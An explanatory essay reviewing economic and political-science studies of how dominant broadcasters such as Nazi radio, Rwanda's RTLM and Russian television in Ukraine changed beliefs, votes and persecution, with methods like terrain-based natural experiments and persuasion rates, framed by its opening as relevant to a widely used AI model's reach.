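# How much dominant broadcasters changed beliefs and behavior, and what this implies for a widely used AI model

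## How the influence of a broadcaster can be measured

Research on media effects examines how much newspapers, radio, television and newer sources change what people believe and do. Scholarly opinion has swung widely. *Persuasion*, a survey of the evidence by DellaVigna and Gentzkow (2009), begins with the journalist Walter Lippmann, who in 1922 saw citizens as largely at the mercy of powerful persuaders, and then turns to the prevailing mid-century view that campaigns and broadcasts had only "minimal effects". Economists and political scientists have since returned to the question with better methods. Some of their most striking cases involve a monopoly broadcaster, which is the only source of its kind that an audience can receive, or a dominant broadcaster, which takes a large share of an audience's attention despite having rivals. These cases are newly relevant because a single AI model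 can now answer the questions of very many people, and broadcasting is the closest earlier case in which anyone has measured the effects of such reach.

Comparing a station's listeners with non-listeners does not measure its influence, because people choose sources they already agree with. Kern and Hainmueller (2009) point out in *Opium for the Masses* that Soviet citizens who tuned in to Radio Liberty, the American-sponsored station aimed at the Soviet Union, almost certainly held different political views from their neighbors before they ever heard it. A difference between listeners and non-listeners could come from the station, the choice to listen, or both, and no survey can separate the two. Earlier researchers on Western broadcasting often had even worse samples, since they could interview only refugees and visitors to the West.

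Following the same people over time gives only limited evidence of a broadcaster's influence. In the 1940s Paul Lazarsfeld and colleagues tracked American voters through presidential campaigns. Most voters became more convinced of what they already believed, and those who consumed the most campaign news were, if anything, the least likely to switch parties. But committed partisans follow campaigns closely and rarely switch, so this pattern would appear whether or not the campaigns influenced anyone.

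A randomized experiment would settle how much influence a broadcaster has, but researchers can only occasionally run one, and propaganda ministries do not help them do it. Alan Gerber and colleagues had the help of a candidate for governor of Texas, whose campaign randomly chose which media markets got its advertisements early and which got them late.

### Hills, transmitters and dates

Researchers therefore look for a natural experiment, a situation in which something unrelated to people's opinions determines who has access to a source. For radio and television, hills often do this by blocking the signal to some areas.

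The plainest example is Yanagizawa-Drott's (2014) *Propaganda and Conflict*, which studies Radio Télévision Libre des Mille Collines (RTLM), the Rwandan station that called for the extermination of the Tutsi minority during the 1994 genocide. RTLM had a main transmitter of 1,000 watts on Mount Muhe, in the home region of leading extremist politicians, and a second of 100 watts in the capital, Kigali. Its founders probably chose these sites to reach as many sympathetic listeners as possible. Simply comparing villages near a transmitter with villages far away would therefore mix the effects of the radio with those of regional politics. To avoid this, the study controls for each village's distance from the transmitter, its altitude and the unevenness of its ground, and compares villages only within the same commune, a larger administrative unit. The remaining differences in reception depend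 on whether a hilltop happens to block the line of sight between the transmitter and the village, which is close to chance.

Studies of this kind calculate a broadcaster's coverage with a signal propagation model, which is engineering software that predicts where a broadcast will arrive and how strongly. In Rwanda, for example, no one measured reception on the ground in 1994. *Do Television and Radio Destroy Social Capital?* (Olken 2009), a study of village life in Indonesia, was the first to use such a model in this way.

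In empty space, the power of a signal falls with the square of the distance. Over real ground, mountains block the signal, though part of it bends around the peaks (less so at higher frequencies), and the curvature of the earth weakens it further. Olken used software called the Irregular Terrain Model, which calculates the signal loss between two antennas from their positions and heights, the frequency, a few properties of the ground and air, and an elevation map of the terrain between them. He subtracted this loss from the transmitter's power to get the signal strength at a receiver in each subdistrict. Where a channel had several transmitters, he used the strongest result.

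Predicted signal strength still depends on distance from the transmitter as well as terrain. To separate the two, Olken ran the model again as if every subdistrict had a clear line of sight to the transmitter. If two subdistricts have the same strength in this second calculation but different strengths in the first, the difference comes almost entirely from what lies between them and the transmitter. Holding the second figure constant therefore isolated the part of reception that comes from topography. Reports from village heads also supported the predictions. For all 11 national channels, the share of village heads who said they could receive the channel rose steeply with its predicted strength.

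Yanagizawa-Drott used the same model for RTLM, at a higher resolution. The software predicted whether an ordinary receiver would pick up the station in each 90-by-90-meter square. A village's coverage is the share of its area with predicted reception.

The Irregular Terrain Model estimates the median signal loss, and how the signal varies over time and place, for frequencies between 20 MHz and 20 GHz (Institute for Telecommunication Sciences, *Irregular Terrain Model (ITM)*). German radio in the 1930s used AM transmission at frequencies well below that range, so the model's coverage predictions for Germany call for more caution than those for Rwanda. *Radio and the Rise of the Nazis in Prewar Germany* (Adena, Enikolopov and colleagues, 2015) applies the model to Germany, but it also has local radio subscription rates for 1931 to 1933, which measure radio ownership more directly.

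Like hills, the dates when channels arrived can help researchers measure television's influence. Before 1993 most of Indonesia could receive only the government channel. Private stations then spread unevenly, so Olken could test whether village life changed more where more channels arrived. This method is called difference-in-differences because it compares two changes. Lasting differences between places don't bias the result, since each place is compared with its own past. The method does assume that the two groups of places would have changed in parallel without the new source. *Learning the Effect of Persuasion via Difference-in-Differences* (Jun and Lee, 2024) adapts this assumption to the study of persuasion. If the channels went first to towns that were already modernizing fast, the method would wrongly attribute the effects of modernization to television.

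When Hitler became chancellor of Germany in January 1933, the political line of the radio reversed within days, but most transmitters stayed where they were. Adena and colleagues can therefore compare the same districts under opposite messages.

Researchers can also use a regression discontinuity design where access to a broadcaster jumps at a threshold, such as a regional border. People just on either side of the threshold should be much alike, so a jump in their behavior at the same point is evidence that the broadcaster had an effect. *Persuasion Effects in Regression Discontinuity Designs* (Jun and Lee, 2025) works out what can be learned about persuasion from such comparisons, with Italian television as one of its applications.

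### Coverage and exposure

Coverage is whether, or how well, people in a place can receive a broadcaster's signal. Exposure is whether a person listens or watches. The two can differ greatly, and researchers have to find out by how much in each case.

In East Germany in the late 1980s, whether people watched West German television was unusually closely linked to whether they could receive it. The signal reached most of the country, but terrain and distance from the western transmitters largely cut off the Dresden district in the southeast. Kern and Hainmueller use a survey of young East Germans in which 65% of respondents in the other districts watched West German television daily and 2% never did. In the Dresden district, 5% watched daily and 64% never did, though about three in ten still watched less often than daily.

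In other settings, the link between reception and exposure is weaker. Each extra television channel that a Javanese village could receive was associated with about seven more minutes of television per person per day and, because radio and television signals tend to occur together, about seven more minutes of radio. Total listening and viewing rose by 8%. With such a small difference in exposure, a study can detect an effect only if the effect is strong or the study covers a great many villages.

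The coverage effect, which statisticians call the intention-to-treat effect, is the difference in outcome between places with and without the signal, whether or not people tuned in. The exposure effect is the estimated change in those who tuned in because the signal was there. Researchers calculate it by dividing the coverage effect by the difference in exposure. For example, if a party's vote share is three percentage points higher where a station is available, and availability raises the share of people who listen by 50 percentage points, then the average change among those extra listeners is six percentage points.

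Comparing East German districts with and without a Western television signal measures the effect only on people whose viewing depended on whether they could receive it. It leaves out those who would have found a way to watch wherever they lived and those who would never have watched, since the signal made no difference to what they did. In Kern and Hainmueller's sample, viewing depended on the signal for 62% of respondents. For a niche channel, this group may be a small and unusual part of the public.

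The effect of listening can't always be calculated from the effect of coverage. No records of who listened to RTLM survive, so Yanagizawa-Drott estimates only a coverage effect. In the 1991 census, 34% of households in the communes studied owned a radio, but ownership is a poor measure of exposure because people also listen to other people's radios and repeat what they hear. Broadcasts can also affect people or places outside the signal's reach through those inside it. A study that ignores these spillovers will count places the broadcasts changed indirectly as unaffected.

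The coverage effect is usually more useful for judging what a station did to a country, because it includes the people who never tuned in, while the exposure effect is more useful for judging how persuasive a message is to a person who hears it. Quoting one as if it were the other can easily lead to an error of a factor of two or more.

### What has to be true

All of this rests on two assumptions, and neither is open to direct proof.

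Among the places being compared, access to the signal must be unrelated to prior opinion. This assumption can fail if broadcasters put transmitters where their supporters live, or where most people live, as in Weimar Germany. It can also fail if audiences move. If East Germans who wanted Western television had left Dresden, the people remaining would have been a select group. Kern and Hainmueller think this is very unlikely, because the state controlled jobs and housing so tightly that the average East German moved across a county border about once in 64 years. They also find that the communists' vote share in the Dresden district was close to average in the state elections of 1946, before television. Yanagizawa-Drott makes a similar check. If chance alone determined which villages had a hill blocking the signal, coverage should not predict a village's other characteristics, such as its population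 density or distance from a main road, and in the data it does not.

The signal must also affect people only through what they hear or watch. A ridge that blocks a radio wave may also block a road, keeping out traders, soldiers or newspapers. It will usually block several stations at once, which is why Olken does not try to separate the effect of television from that of radio. Districts can also differ in ways unrelated to reception. If Dresden had been a notably worse place to live, its residents might have resented the regime for that reason rather than because of television. Kern and Hainmueller compare it with seven other districts on two dozen measures, from housing space and air pollution to divorce, and find nothing to suggest that it was fundamentally different.

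Because nobody can check for every possible difference, researchers add placebo tests, which look for an effect where the broadcasts could not have caused one. If they find one, something other than the broadcasts must be producing it. Adena and colleagues test whether radio signal "predicts" outcomes from before German radio carried political news. Yanagizawa-Drott tests whether violence was also higher in areas covered by another station, which did not broadcast calls for genocide. This helps address the worry about ridges and roads, because hills block both stations' signals in much the same way. When a channel spreads town by town, researchers can also test whether towns that received it after an election had already shifted before the vote.

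A placebo test that finds no effect offers little reassurance if its margin of error is as wide as the effect in the main study, because it could have missed an effect of that size. Placebo tests also don't help with an effect that reaches covered and uncovered places alike, because comparisons between places cannot detect it.

### The persuasion rate

A difference of three percentage points may mean that a whole population heard a feeble message or that a few people heard a powerful one. To put different studies on one scale, many researchers convert their results into a persuasion rate, a measure that Stefano DellaVigna and Ethan Kaplan introduced in 2007 in work on the American channel Fox News. The idea is simple enough. Of the people exposed who would not otherwise have acted or voted as the message urges, what share do so because of it? The formula is

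f = [(yT − yC) / (eT − eC)] × 1 / (1 − y0)

Here f is the persuasion rate, T is the group with the signal (or the leaflet, or the phone call), and C is the group without it. The terms yT and yC are the shares of each group that do what the message urges, such as voting for a certain party, and eT and eC are the shares exposed to the message. The term y0 is the share who would have acted that way without any message.

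Suppose that half of the households covered by a station listen to it, that nobody elsewhere does, and that the party it favors gets 33% of the vote in covered places and 30% in the rest. Then the persuasion rate f is 0.03 / 0.5 / 0.7, or about 8.6%. Of 1,000 covered voters, 500 listen. If listeners resemble everyone else, 150 of them would have voted for the party anyway, which leaves 350 whom the station could win over. The party gains 30 votes, and 30 out of 350 is 8.6%. The station therefore has a coverage effect of three percentage points, an exposure effect of six points and a persuasion rate of 8.6%.

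Dividing by 1 − y0, where y0 is the share of people who would have acted as the message urged without receiving it, corrects for what Jun and Lee call "preaching to the converted". The correction can be large. In an example from DellaVigna and Gentzkow, a mailing raises turnout by only one percentage point. If 10% of the group received it and 80% would have voted anyway, the persuasion rate is 0.01 / (0.1 × 0.2), or 50%.

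Researchers can rarely observe y0 because it describes a world without the message, so they usually use yC instead. The error is small if few people in the uncovered group hear the message or if the effect is small. If 10% of the uncovered households in the example above also listen, perhaps at a friend's house, the exact calculation gives 10.6% and using yC gives 10.7%.

For a sense of scale, DellaVigna and Gentzkow report a persuasion rate of 15.6% for door-to-door canvassing that encouraged people to vote in a 1998 election in New Haven, and 1.0% for mailed cards with the same content. In a 1920s experiment, a card reminding people to register raised registration from 33% to 42%, a persuasion rate of 13.4%. Whether people register or vote is probably easier to change than whom they vote for.

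Jun and Lee (2022), in *Identifying the effect of persuasion*, show that the standard formula generally does not give the true persuasion rate for any group, and often overstates it. The first fraction measures the effect on people who listen because the signal is available, but 1 − y0 refers to the whole population. In the example, suppose 250 of the 500 listeners would have voted for the party anyway. The 30 new votes then come from the other 250, so the true rate among them is 12%. The rate for the whole population could be much lower than 8.6%, because people who never chose to listen might not be persuaded by the message if they were made to hear it.

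Jun and Lee's remedy is to multiply the usual figure by eT − eC, which gives a lower bound for the population as a whole. In the example, the bound is 4.3%, or the 30 new votes divided by all 700 people who would not otherwise have supported the party. Calculating it requires no audience data. When exposure is unknown, DellaVigna and Gentzkow similarly assume that the whole covered group received the message and nobody else did, and they treat the result as a minimum.

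The formula also works only if no listener turns against the party, but propaganda can backfire. If a station won over 50 of the 350 listeners it could persuade and drove away 20 who had supported the party, the net gain would still be 30 votes and the formula would still give 8.6%, although the station had persuaded 14% of the 350. Jun and Lee therefore treat the standard figure as exact only when there is no such backlash, and as a lower bound when there is.

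The rate suits yes-or-no behavior, such as voting for a party. It does not fit answers on a four-point scale of support for a regime, such as those Kern and Hainmueller use, unless someone first chooses a cutoff. It also includes every change in behavior that a message produces, even among people who obey out of fear and do not believe the message.

### Four broadcasters

Four cases have produced some of the most careful work with these methods.

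German radio carried political news favorable to the Weimar Republic's governments from 1929, and Nazi propaganda after Hitler took office on January 30, 1933. Adena and colleagues study how radio's reach was related to election results, Nazi party membership and antisemitic acts between 1928 and the end of the 1930s.

Members of the extremist Hutu Power movement founded RTLM, a Rwandan radio station that broadcast from July 1993 until Tutsi-led rebels took power in July 1994. Yanagizawa-Drott relates the station's signal coverage in each village to the number of villagers whom local courts later prosecuted for taking part in the genocide.

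West Germany's two main public television channels, ARD and ZDF, were available across most of communist East Germany. Kern and Hainmueller used a survey from the winter of 1988–89, less than a year before the Berlin Wall fell, to examine how access to these channels was related to support for the East German regime.

Mediaset, the Italian businessman Silvio Berlusconi's commercial television network, spread through Italy in stages in the early 1980s, broadcasting only entertainment. *The Political Legacy of Entertainment TV* (Durante, Pinotti and Tesei, 2019) examines the relationship between early access to the network and votes for Berlusconi's party from 1994, when he first ran for office.

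None of these broadcasters had an audience entirely to itself.

| Broadcaster | What else the audience could turn to | How close to a monopoly |
|---|---|---|
| German radio, early 1933 | Newspapers, under restriction from February; the Nazis closed the independent ones by summer | Control of one whole medium, beside a press that was still partly free |
| RTLM, 1993–94 | Government-owned Radio Rwanda; 30 to 60 independent newspapers, with few rural readers | Dominant, with rivals |
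| East German state television, 1980s | ARD and ZDF, wherever their signals arrived | Close to a monopoly only where Western signals failed, chiefly around Dresden |
| Mediaset, from the 1980s | The public broadcaster RAI | Dominant in commercial television, beside a large public rival |

A broadcaster's control of a medium can also differ from its share of people's attention. The Nazis kept every rival party except their coalition partner off the radio, yet in 1934 only a third of German households had a set. In Rwanda, RTLM shared the airwaves with the government station, Radio Rwanda, but listeners distrusted Radio Rwanda's news, and most Rwandans had no source of news other than radio. Measured by attention, RTLM may have been more dominant than Nazi radio, even though it had a rival.

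In Germany, Rwanda and Italy, the powerful broadcaster's signal varies from place to place, so the estimates describe that broadcaster's effect. In East Germany, the signal that varies is a competitor's. State television kept its near-monopoly in the Dresden district, so comparing Dresden with other districts measures how people's views changed where a rival broke that near-monopoly.

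## German radio before and after the Nazis took control of it

A broadcaster can win support for a cause by strengthening a view people already hold or moving them to act on it (reinforcement), or by persuading them of a new view (conversion). A station that can only reinforce may deepen a country's divisions, but it will struggle to build a majority for something most people reject.

Lazarsfeld's studies of American voters found that campaigns mostly reinforced the preferences voters already had. Lazarsfeld, a refugee from Europe, was drawn to the subject by the influence Hitler seemed to gain through propaganda, but he studied voters in Ohio. Selb and Munzert (2018), in *Examining a Most Likely Case for Strong Campaign Effects*, point out that American presidential campaigns are an unlikely place to find large effects, because neither side usually has a clear advantage. Germany in the early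 1930s is a far more likely place to find them.

Joseph Goebbels, the Nazi propaganda minister, said in August 1933 that the Nazis could not have taken power, or used it as they had, without the radio. Historians have never agreed on whether he was right, and nobody had tested the claim with systematic data before Adena and colleagues did.

### One network, three editorial lines

German radio began in 1923 and 1924 with nine regional companies, which broadcast concerts, plays, lectures, weather and sport. A 1926 regulation forbade political content, and no party campaigned on the air before the May 1928 election. In 1929 the Nazis and other right-wing parties organized a referendum on a law to repudiate Germany's war reparations, and the government campaigned against the law on the radio. From then on the stations carried more and more political news, talks and speeches with a pro-government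 slant.

Adena and colleagues documented the change by counting politicians' appearances on the radio.

| Parliamentary election | Politicians on the radio during the campaign | Nazi vote |
|---|---|---|
| May 1928 | No campaigning on the air | 2.6% |
| September 1930 | All major parties except the Nazis and the Communists | 18.2% |
| July 1932 | Government 16 times, Nazis 3 times | 37.3% |
| November 1932 | Government 17 times, Nazis never | 33.1% |
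| March 1933 | Nazis 28 times, including 16 speeches by Hitler; their coalition partner 12 times | 43.9% |

In the presidential election of spring 1932, only the incumbent, Paul von Hindenburg, had airtime, and he used it against Hitler. Hitler did not speak on the radio until he became chancellor.

This history gives the study its main strength. Suppose that districts with good reception were richer or more urban, and therefore less supportive of the Nazis. A comparison in 1930 would then show fewer Nazi votes where radio reached, even if the broadcasts had no effect. But the same difference between districts should also mean fewer Nazi votes in those places in March 1933. If the relationship between reception and the Nazi vote reverses just when the broadcasts become pro-Nazi, a fixed difference between districts can't explain the reversal.

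The radio network kept growing, so new transmitters could still confuse the comparison. Adena and colleagues therefore repeated the analysis with each district's signal strength fixed at its 1928 level, then at its July 1932 and March 1933 levels. In all three versions, better reception went with slower growth in Nazi support in 1930 and faster growth in March 1933, when the content of the broadcasts had changed but the signal strength used in the analysis had not.

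Subscription records show how radio listening varied with signal strength. Radio owners paid a fee of two marks a month, about the price of a newspaper subscription, and the average district had 18.9 subscriptions per 100 households in 1931 and 26.5 in 1933. Subscriptions rose with signal strength only within a middle range. Below it, reception was too poor for a better signal to help, and above it, reception was already good. Adena and colleagues used this pattern to predict each district's subscription rate from its signal strength. The predicted rate is more useful than the actual rate for measuring radio's influence because it leaves out people's own reasons for buying a radio.

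Much of Germany is too flat for hills alone to provide the natural experiment, as they do in Rwanda. The study therefore also uses distance from the transmitters, which stood in or near big cities. This makes it more dependent on statistical controls, which include population, distance to the nearest city, religion, occupation, unemployment and the votes of 1924, among other things. Signal strength in 1933 was still somewhat correlated with the nationalist vote of 1924 after controlling for population, location and social makeup, so the study also controls for the earlier votes.

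The placebo tests are reassuring. In 120 tests of whether later signal strength predicted election results from 1920 to 1928, four results were significant at the 5% level, compared with about six expected by chance. Reception had no significant relationship with the Nazi vote in 1928, when radio was still apolitical. An index combining the characteristics of well-covered districts also did not predict changes in the Nazi vote, apart from one weak correlation in 1933 that ran against the main result.

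### How many votes

Actual radio subscription rates had a standard deviation of 8.2 percentage points across districts, which is roughly how far a typical district was from the average. In districts where the predicted subscription rate was higher by that amount, the Nazi vote share grew by 1.8 points less between 1928 and 1930, but by 1.0 point more between November 1932 and March 1933.

Adena and colleagues estimated radio's effect on the national result by setting the predicted subscription rate to zero everywhere. They calculate that without radio, the Nazis would have won 22.3% of the vote in September 1930 instead of 18.2%. The Social Democrats came first with 24.5%, so the Nazis would have been close to becoming the largest party more than two years before Hitler took office. Without radio from January 1933 onward, the Nazis would have won 41.0% in March instead of 43.9%. That 2.9-point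 difference, after only five weeks of propaganda, is about a quarter of the party's gain between November and March.

The second figure is much less certain than the first. The paper's standard errors imply a 95% confidence interval of about 1.5 to 6.7 points for 1930 and roughly zero to 6 points for March 1933. Using signal strength instead of predicted subscriptions gives a somewhat firmer result for 1933. The calculations for both years assume that radio's effect grows in proportion to subscriptions, from zero up to the level of an average district. They cannot detect a nationwide effect shared by places with and without radio.

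Some of the other estimates are hard to take at face value. One relates changes in subscriptions between 1931 and 1932 to changes in the Nazi vote, using only the part of the change in subscriptions that signal strength predicts. It implies that one extra subscription per 100 households lowered the Nazi vote share by 2.1 percentage points. Each new subscription would then have lost the Nazis as many votes as two whole households cast. Group listening was common and people repeated what they heard, so some spillover is likely, but surely not that much. The margin of error is wide, and its lower end is close to the study's more modest results.

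The central estimates in "Radio and the Rise of the Nazis in Prewar Germany" suggest that one month of Nazi radio undid a little over half the effect of four years of pro-government radio. For each point of predicted subscriptions, radio lowered the Nazi vote share by 0.22 points in 1930 and raised it by 0.13 points in 1933. The paper describes this as a complete reversal, which is within the margins of error.

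Even the 0.13 may not measure the appeal of Nazi broadcasts alone. At the end of January 1933, listeners began to hear Hitler and stopped hearing the people who had warned them against him. Districts with good reception had been getting more of those warnings, so they might have moved toward the Nazis in February even if the warnings had been replaced by concerts instead of Nazi broadcasts. The study can't separate these two effects.

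### Whom the broadcasts moved

Adena and colleagues estimate a persuasion rate of 36.8% for the 1930 message, "do not vote for the extremist parties", and 9.8% for the 1933 message, "vote for the Nazis". The 1930 rate means that more than a third of the listeners who would otherwise have voted for an extremist party did not. Both rates depend on the number of listeners of voting age per subscription. Adena and colleagues assumed four, but no one knows the true number.

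It seems odd that a mild government program had almost four times the effect of Goebbels's 1933 campaign, but the paper gives several reasons. The Nazi campaign was shorter and was aimed mainly at poor workers with little education, who were among the least likely to own a radio. Listeners could also follow the government's message by voting for any of several parties or by staying at home, while following the Nazi message meant voting for one particular party.

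Another possible reason is the audience's prior beliefs. The Nazi vote multiplied sevenfold between 1928 and 1930, so most people who voted Nazi in 1930 had never done so before. Many of those tempted to join them can't have been deeply committed. Talking an undecided person out of supporting a new party is easier than converting a lifelong Social Democrat or Catholic Center voter to it. By March 1933, the people who still resisted the Nazis had done so through several campaigns.

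Other results fit this reading. In the 1929 referendum, the standard 8.2-point difference in predicted subscriptions lowered support for the right-wing proposal by 2 percentage points, or about a ninth. People had not voted on that question before. In the 1932 presidential election, voters were choosing between two of the most famous men in Germany. The effects were in the expected direction (up for Hindenburg, down for Hitler), but only one of four estimates was statistically significant.

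The contrast is sharper for party membership. In 1932 pro-government radio had no detectable effect on how many people joined the Nazi party. Those who joined while the party was still out of power were probably its firmest supporters, and hostile news did not put them off. From February to May 1933, new memberships rose significantly faster where reception was better. Adena and colleagues write that radio propaganda persuaded 58% of the people who joined in this period, but this appears to be a mistake. For a district with average radio subscriptions, their coefficient implies 58% more new members than there would have been without radio, which means radio was responsible for about 37% of those who joined.

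That is still a large effect, much larger than the effect on votes. But people may join a party that has just taken over the state to help their careers. Listeners who heard Hitler on the radio day after day learned who was now in charge, and some may have joined for that reason without changing their beliefs, so votes in a secret ballot are better evidence of what people believed.

Because the data describe districts, not individuals, they can't show how many of the new Nazi voters of 1933 were converts. Radio had little effect on turnout, so the gain probably did not come mainly from sympathizers who would otherwise have stayed at home. But its effect on the Nazi vote was stronger in districts with more self-employed people, farm workers and family helpers, groups in which the Nazis were already doing well. Radio probably both reinforced existing views and converted some voters, with most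 of its effect on people who already leaned toward the Nazis.

### Terror, press bans and Hitler's speeches

The election of March 1933 was only partly free. After the Reichstag fire in late February, an emergency decree suspended most civil liberties and restricted the press. The police arrested Communist leaders, and Nazis attacked Social Democratic meetings and moved against left-wing newspapers. Radio alone cannot explain the result. The Nazi vote rose by 10.8 percentage points between November and March. If radio accounts for 2.9 of them, the remaining 7.9 came from terror, censorship, the prestige of office, every other form of campaigning, and any effect radio had on the country as a whole.

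Terror would distort the comparison between districts if it was worse where radio reception was good, but not if it was equal everywhere, since it would then raise the Nazi vote with and without radio. Adena and colleagues find that their results hold when they adjust for the number of local newspapers and cinemas and for Hitler's speeches in 1932, but none of the controls they list measures political violence in February 1933. If Nazi thugs kept more left-wing voters at home in and around the cities with transmitters, that intimidation accounts for part of the 2.9 points. The pro-government result of 1930 does not have this problem, which is another reason to trust it more.

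Some historians doubt that Nazi propaganda achieved much. Adena and colleagues quote Clemens Zimmermann, who argued in 2006 that Goebbels's constant boasting had misled later historians into believing that his propaganda worked. The estimated effect of 2.9 points is far too small to support Goebbels's claim that the Nazis owed their power to radio, especially as Hitler became chancellor before his party had any real access to it. But if the central estimate is right, the effect is too large to dismiss.

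The best quantitative support for the skeptics comes from Selb and Munzert, who studied Hitler's public speeches. Several German states banned him from speaking in the mid-1920s, but he later appeared in public on a scale that none of his rivals matched. Between the end of the Bavarian ban in March 1927 and the election of March 1933, he made 455 appearances, before crowds that Selb and Munzert estimate totaled at least 4.5 million.

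Because Hitler tended to speak in populous places and, from 1932, in places near an airfield, Selb and Munzert estimated how likely each county was to receive a visit, and paired counties within ten kilometers of a speech with similar counties farther away. They compared how the Nazi vote changed in each pair from one election to the next. Most of the estimated effects on the Nazi vote, the Communist vote and turnout were within one percentage point of zero, and hardly any were statistically significant. Neither the size of the crowd nor the number of visits made a systematic difference.

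Selb and Munzert found one clear exception, the second round of the 1932 presidential election. Hindenburg limited the campaign to six days and hardly campaigned in person, while Hitler hired an airplane and spoke 21 times across the country. Hitler's visits raised his vote, but by far too little to win. Selb and Munzert connect this to earlier evidence that campaign effects fade quickly, for example because the other side can respond. They also tried to measure the fading directly, but the results were inconclusive.

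The two studies conflict less than they first appear to, although one found that radio affected the Nazi vote and the other found little effect from Hitler's speeches. In March 1933, a district with substantially more radio than average gave the Nazis about one extra percentage point of the vote. Most estimates for a visit by Hitler are within a point of zero, so a visit could have had an effect nearly as large as radio's. Selb and Munzert also measure only what a visit added to everything else the party was doing. Their comparison would miss some of the effect if newspapers or travelers spread the excitement well beyond the local area, though they left a buffer zone around each speech to reduce this problem.

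Still, there are good reasons to expect radio to have had a larger effect than rallies. People who went to hear Hitler had chosen to do so, and many must have supported him already. People bought radios mostly for music, sport and entertainment, and heard political broadcasts as well. A speech lasted an evening, while the radio campaign of 1933 ran daily for five weeks. Above all, opponents could reply to a rally but not to a broadcast on a government-controlled network. Selb and Munzert conclude that Nazi propaganda took full effect only once the party had begun to control the state and the mass media.

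### Radio under the dictatorship

After the summer of 1933, election results no longer measured opinion, because the Nazi Party was the only legal party. Adena and colleagues instead examine how ordinary Germans treated their Jewish neighbors.

The data cover 1,332 cities from 1929 to 1934 and include whether each city had any antisemitic attack, harassment or public agitation. Before 1933, such incidents were rarer where radio reception was better, but the difference was not statistically significant. In 1933 and 1934, they were significantly more common where reception was better. Antisemitic broadcasts were still fairly infrequent then. They became prominent in September 1935, when the regime announced its race laws, then receded until November 1938, and were constant from 1939.

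For the later period the authors use three measures of persecution.

The first measure is the number of Jews deported from each city up to 1942. Until then, deportation depended heavily on local hostility, since most of the Gestapo's cases against Jews began with a denunciation by a non-Jewish resident. From 1942, it was systematic everywhere. The average city had 11.7 deportations, and cities where the radio signal was one standard deviation stronger had 21% more.

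The second is the number of antisemitic letters that residents sent to *Der Stürmer*, a Nazi newspaper, between 1935 and 1938. The average was 1.76 letters per city, and a radio signal one standard deviation stronger was associated with 22% more letters. Writing to the newspaper was voluntary, so this probably comes closest of the three to measuring conviction.

The third is whether anyone damaged or destroyed the city's synagogue or prayer room in the pogroms of November 1938. Radio had no significant effect on this, probably because party officials organized the violence and Nazis carried out most of it, so it happened whether or not local people had been listening.

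These results are weaker evidence than the election results. The content of the broadcasts never reversed again, so the study can only compare cities with stronger and weaker signals and rely on controls to account for other differences between them. It also lacks subscription data for these years, so its figures measure only the effect of coverage. Placebo tests give the results some support, since signal strength in the 1930s did not predict crime rates between 1900 and 1920 or attacks on Jews in the 1920s in any of the 20 tests.

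### Prior antisemitism and backfire

The averages don't show the large differences between cities. To see whether prior beliefs explain these differences, Adena and colleagues used two measures of antisemitism from before the Nazi broadcasts.

One measure of local opinion in 1935 is whether a town had a pogrom almost six centuries earlier. During the Black Death of 1348 to 1350, people in many German towns blamed the plague on Jews and murdered them, while other towns with a Jewish community had no pogrom. This history predicts later behavior. At an average signal strength, and with the usual controls, cities with a medieval pogrom had more than twice as many deportations as cities without one. The other measure is the local vote in 1924 for the National Socialist Freedom Party, an antisemitic alliance that included members of the Nazi party while it was banned.

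Nazi radio seems to have backfired in cities that had a medieval Jewish community but no pogrom. In these cities, a signal one standard deviation stronger was associated with 28% fewer deportations and 45% fewer letters to *Der Stürmer*. In cities with a pogrom, the coefficients imply that the same increase was associated with roughly 14% more deportations and 17% more letters.

According to the working paper, the effect of radio in pogrom cities was 2.6 to 3.8 times the effect in an average city. That comparison appears to use the difference in effect between cities with and without medieval pogroms. The effect in the pogrom cities themselves, calculated from the same coefficients, is close to the national average. The medieval record is therefore mainly useful for identifying the places where propaganda failed. The 1924 vote is better evidence that propaganda worked best on a receptive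 audience. Where support for the Freedom Party was one standard deviation above average, the effect of radio was 2.1 times as large for deportations and 1.8 times as large for letters.

Adena and colleagues suggest that people who heard claims about Jews that they knew to be false trusted the regime less, responded less to its other pressures, and in some cases may have hidden Jews. This is plausible, but the backfire finding itself calls for caution because it appears with the medieval measure, in a sample of about 300 cities, and for deportations is significant only at the 10% level. When Adena and colleagues instead divide places by their 1924 vote, radio typically has no effect in the least antisemitic quarter and does not reduce persecution there. They reply, fairly, that a low vote for one extremist party does not prove the absence of antisemitism. Jewish residents could also hear the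 radio, and the broadcasts may have led them to leave sooner where they had somewhere to go and neighbors willing to help. This could be another explanation for the result on deportations, but not for the result on letters.

The paper also concludes from the backfire that at least part of the propaganda's effect must have come from changing listeners' beliefs, whether toward its message or against it. Propaganda might also increase persecution through coordination, by showing listeners what others or the authorities will do without changing what they believe is right. For example, antisemites who hear a broadcast calling for a boycott of Jewish shops can infer that the police will not interfere. The paper argues that such a signal could embolden people who already hated Jews and leave everyone else unmoved, but could never make persecution less common. Persecution did become less common in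 some cities, so coordination cannot explain the whole effect.

The argument is evidence against a simple account of coordination in which listeners learned only that persecution was safe. It does not show that persuasion caused the rise in persecution in hostile cities. The data would look the same if changes in belief explained the whole decline in tolerant cities and coordination explained the whole rise in hostile ones.

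Even in the tolerant cities, the inference is weaker than it sounds, because opponents of the regime also learn from a broadcast what the authorities intend. Someone who had always thought persecution wrong might hear the radio in 1935, realize how much danger the family next door was in, and stop talking about them to officials. That person's behavior would have changed because of information about the state, while their moral views stayed the same. By the definition above, this is coordination, and it reduces persecution. If the backfire is real, it does show that listeners' reactions depended on their own values and that they did not simply obey the broadcasts.

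### Russian television in Ukraine

A second case, with much more recent evidence about prior beliefs, supports the view that one broadcast can push different audiences in opposite directions. In *Electoral Effects of Biased Media*, Peisakhin and Rozenas (2018) studied Ukrainian settlements near the Russian border. Because of the terrain, some settlements received a high-quality signal from Russian analog television while their neighbors received none. They compared how these settlements voted in the 2014 presidential and parliamentary elections, shortly after President Yanukovych had left office and Russia had annexed Crimea, and as a Russian-backed separatist conflict developed in the east.

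They measured prior beliefs by past support for pro-Russian candidates, which is far more direct than using whether a place had a medieval pogrom. Voters who already leaned toward Russia were more likely to follow the Russian message. The broadcasts either had no effect on voters who leaned against Russia or drove them further away. The same pattern appears in precinct returns and in a survey of voters, so it does not depend on guessing about individuals from local averages. The survey also shows that Russian television changed attitudes and did not only bring existing supporters to the polls.

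Reinforcement can do harm even when listeners already agree with a broadcast, because it can turn mild sympathy into firm conviction and lead people to vote accordingly. In Ukraine, the broadcasts polarized voters, leaving the two groups further apart than they would otherwise have been.

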